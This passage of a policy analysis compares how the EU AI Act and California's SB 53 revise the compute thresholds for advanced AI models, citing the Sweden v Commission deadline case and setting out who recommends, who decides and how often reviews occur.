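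A duty to review and explain addresses the problem that has actually occurred. Article 51(3) sets no deadline, but the Omnibus shows that lawmakers can write a firmer duty. As reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, it requires the Commission to adopt delegated acts by 2 August 2027 on high-risk AI systems that other EU product laws already cover.

A regulator's duty to act is easier to enforce when it has a deadline. EU law on biocides, such as disinfectants and insect repellents, required the Commission to adopt delegated acts by December 2013 with criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline, partly because it wanted to assess the economic effects first. Sweden sued, and in *Sweden v Commission* (2015), Case T-521/14, the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by failing to act. The AI Act sets no deadline for revising its threshold,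 so a government that brought a similar case would first have to prove that a change was necessary, a point experts dispute.

Even after losing in court, the Commission did not adopt the criteria until September 2017, almost four years late. A deadline for publishing a reasoned conclusion about the AI threshold would be easier to meet than a deadline for changing the threshold, and it would not push officials into a change that the evidence doesn't support.

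### California's alternative

Under California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, only the legislature can change the thresholds. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

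The law also requires the department to consider factors including whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. The department must take account of the views of academics, companies, the open-source community and government bodies, and report its recommendations to the legislature.

| | AI Act | California's SB 53 |
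|---|---|---|
| Who recommends a change | The AI Office, inside the Commission | The Department of Technology |
| Who decides | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | The legislature |
| Date for a review | None | Every year |
| Report if nothing changes | Not required | Required |

California's procedure provides more democratic control and makes inaction visible, but it may be slower. Most California laws take effect on 1 January of the year after they pass, so a recommendation made in January 2027 would normally change the threshold in January 2028 at the earliest. Lawmakers can make an urgent bill effective immediately with a two-thirds vote. They can also ignore the recommendation, which would leave the 10^26 threshold in place however outdated it had become.

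The EU could copy the annual report without giving up delegated acts. Parliament could then debate the threshold even in years when there was no change to veto. A later Commission could drop the report unless lawmakers had written it into the Act.
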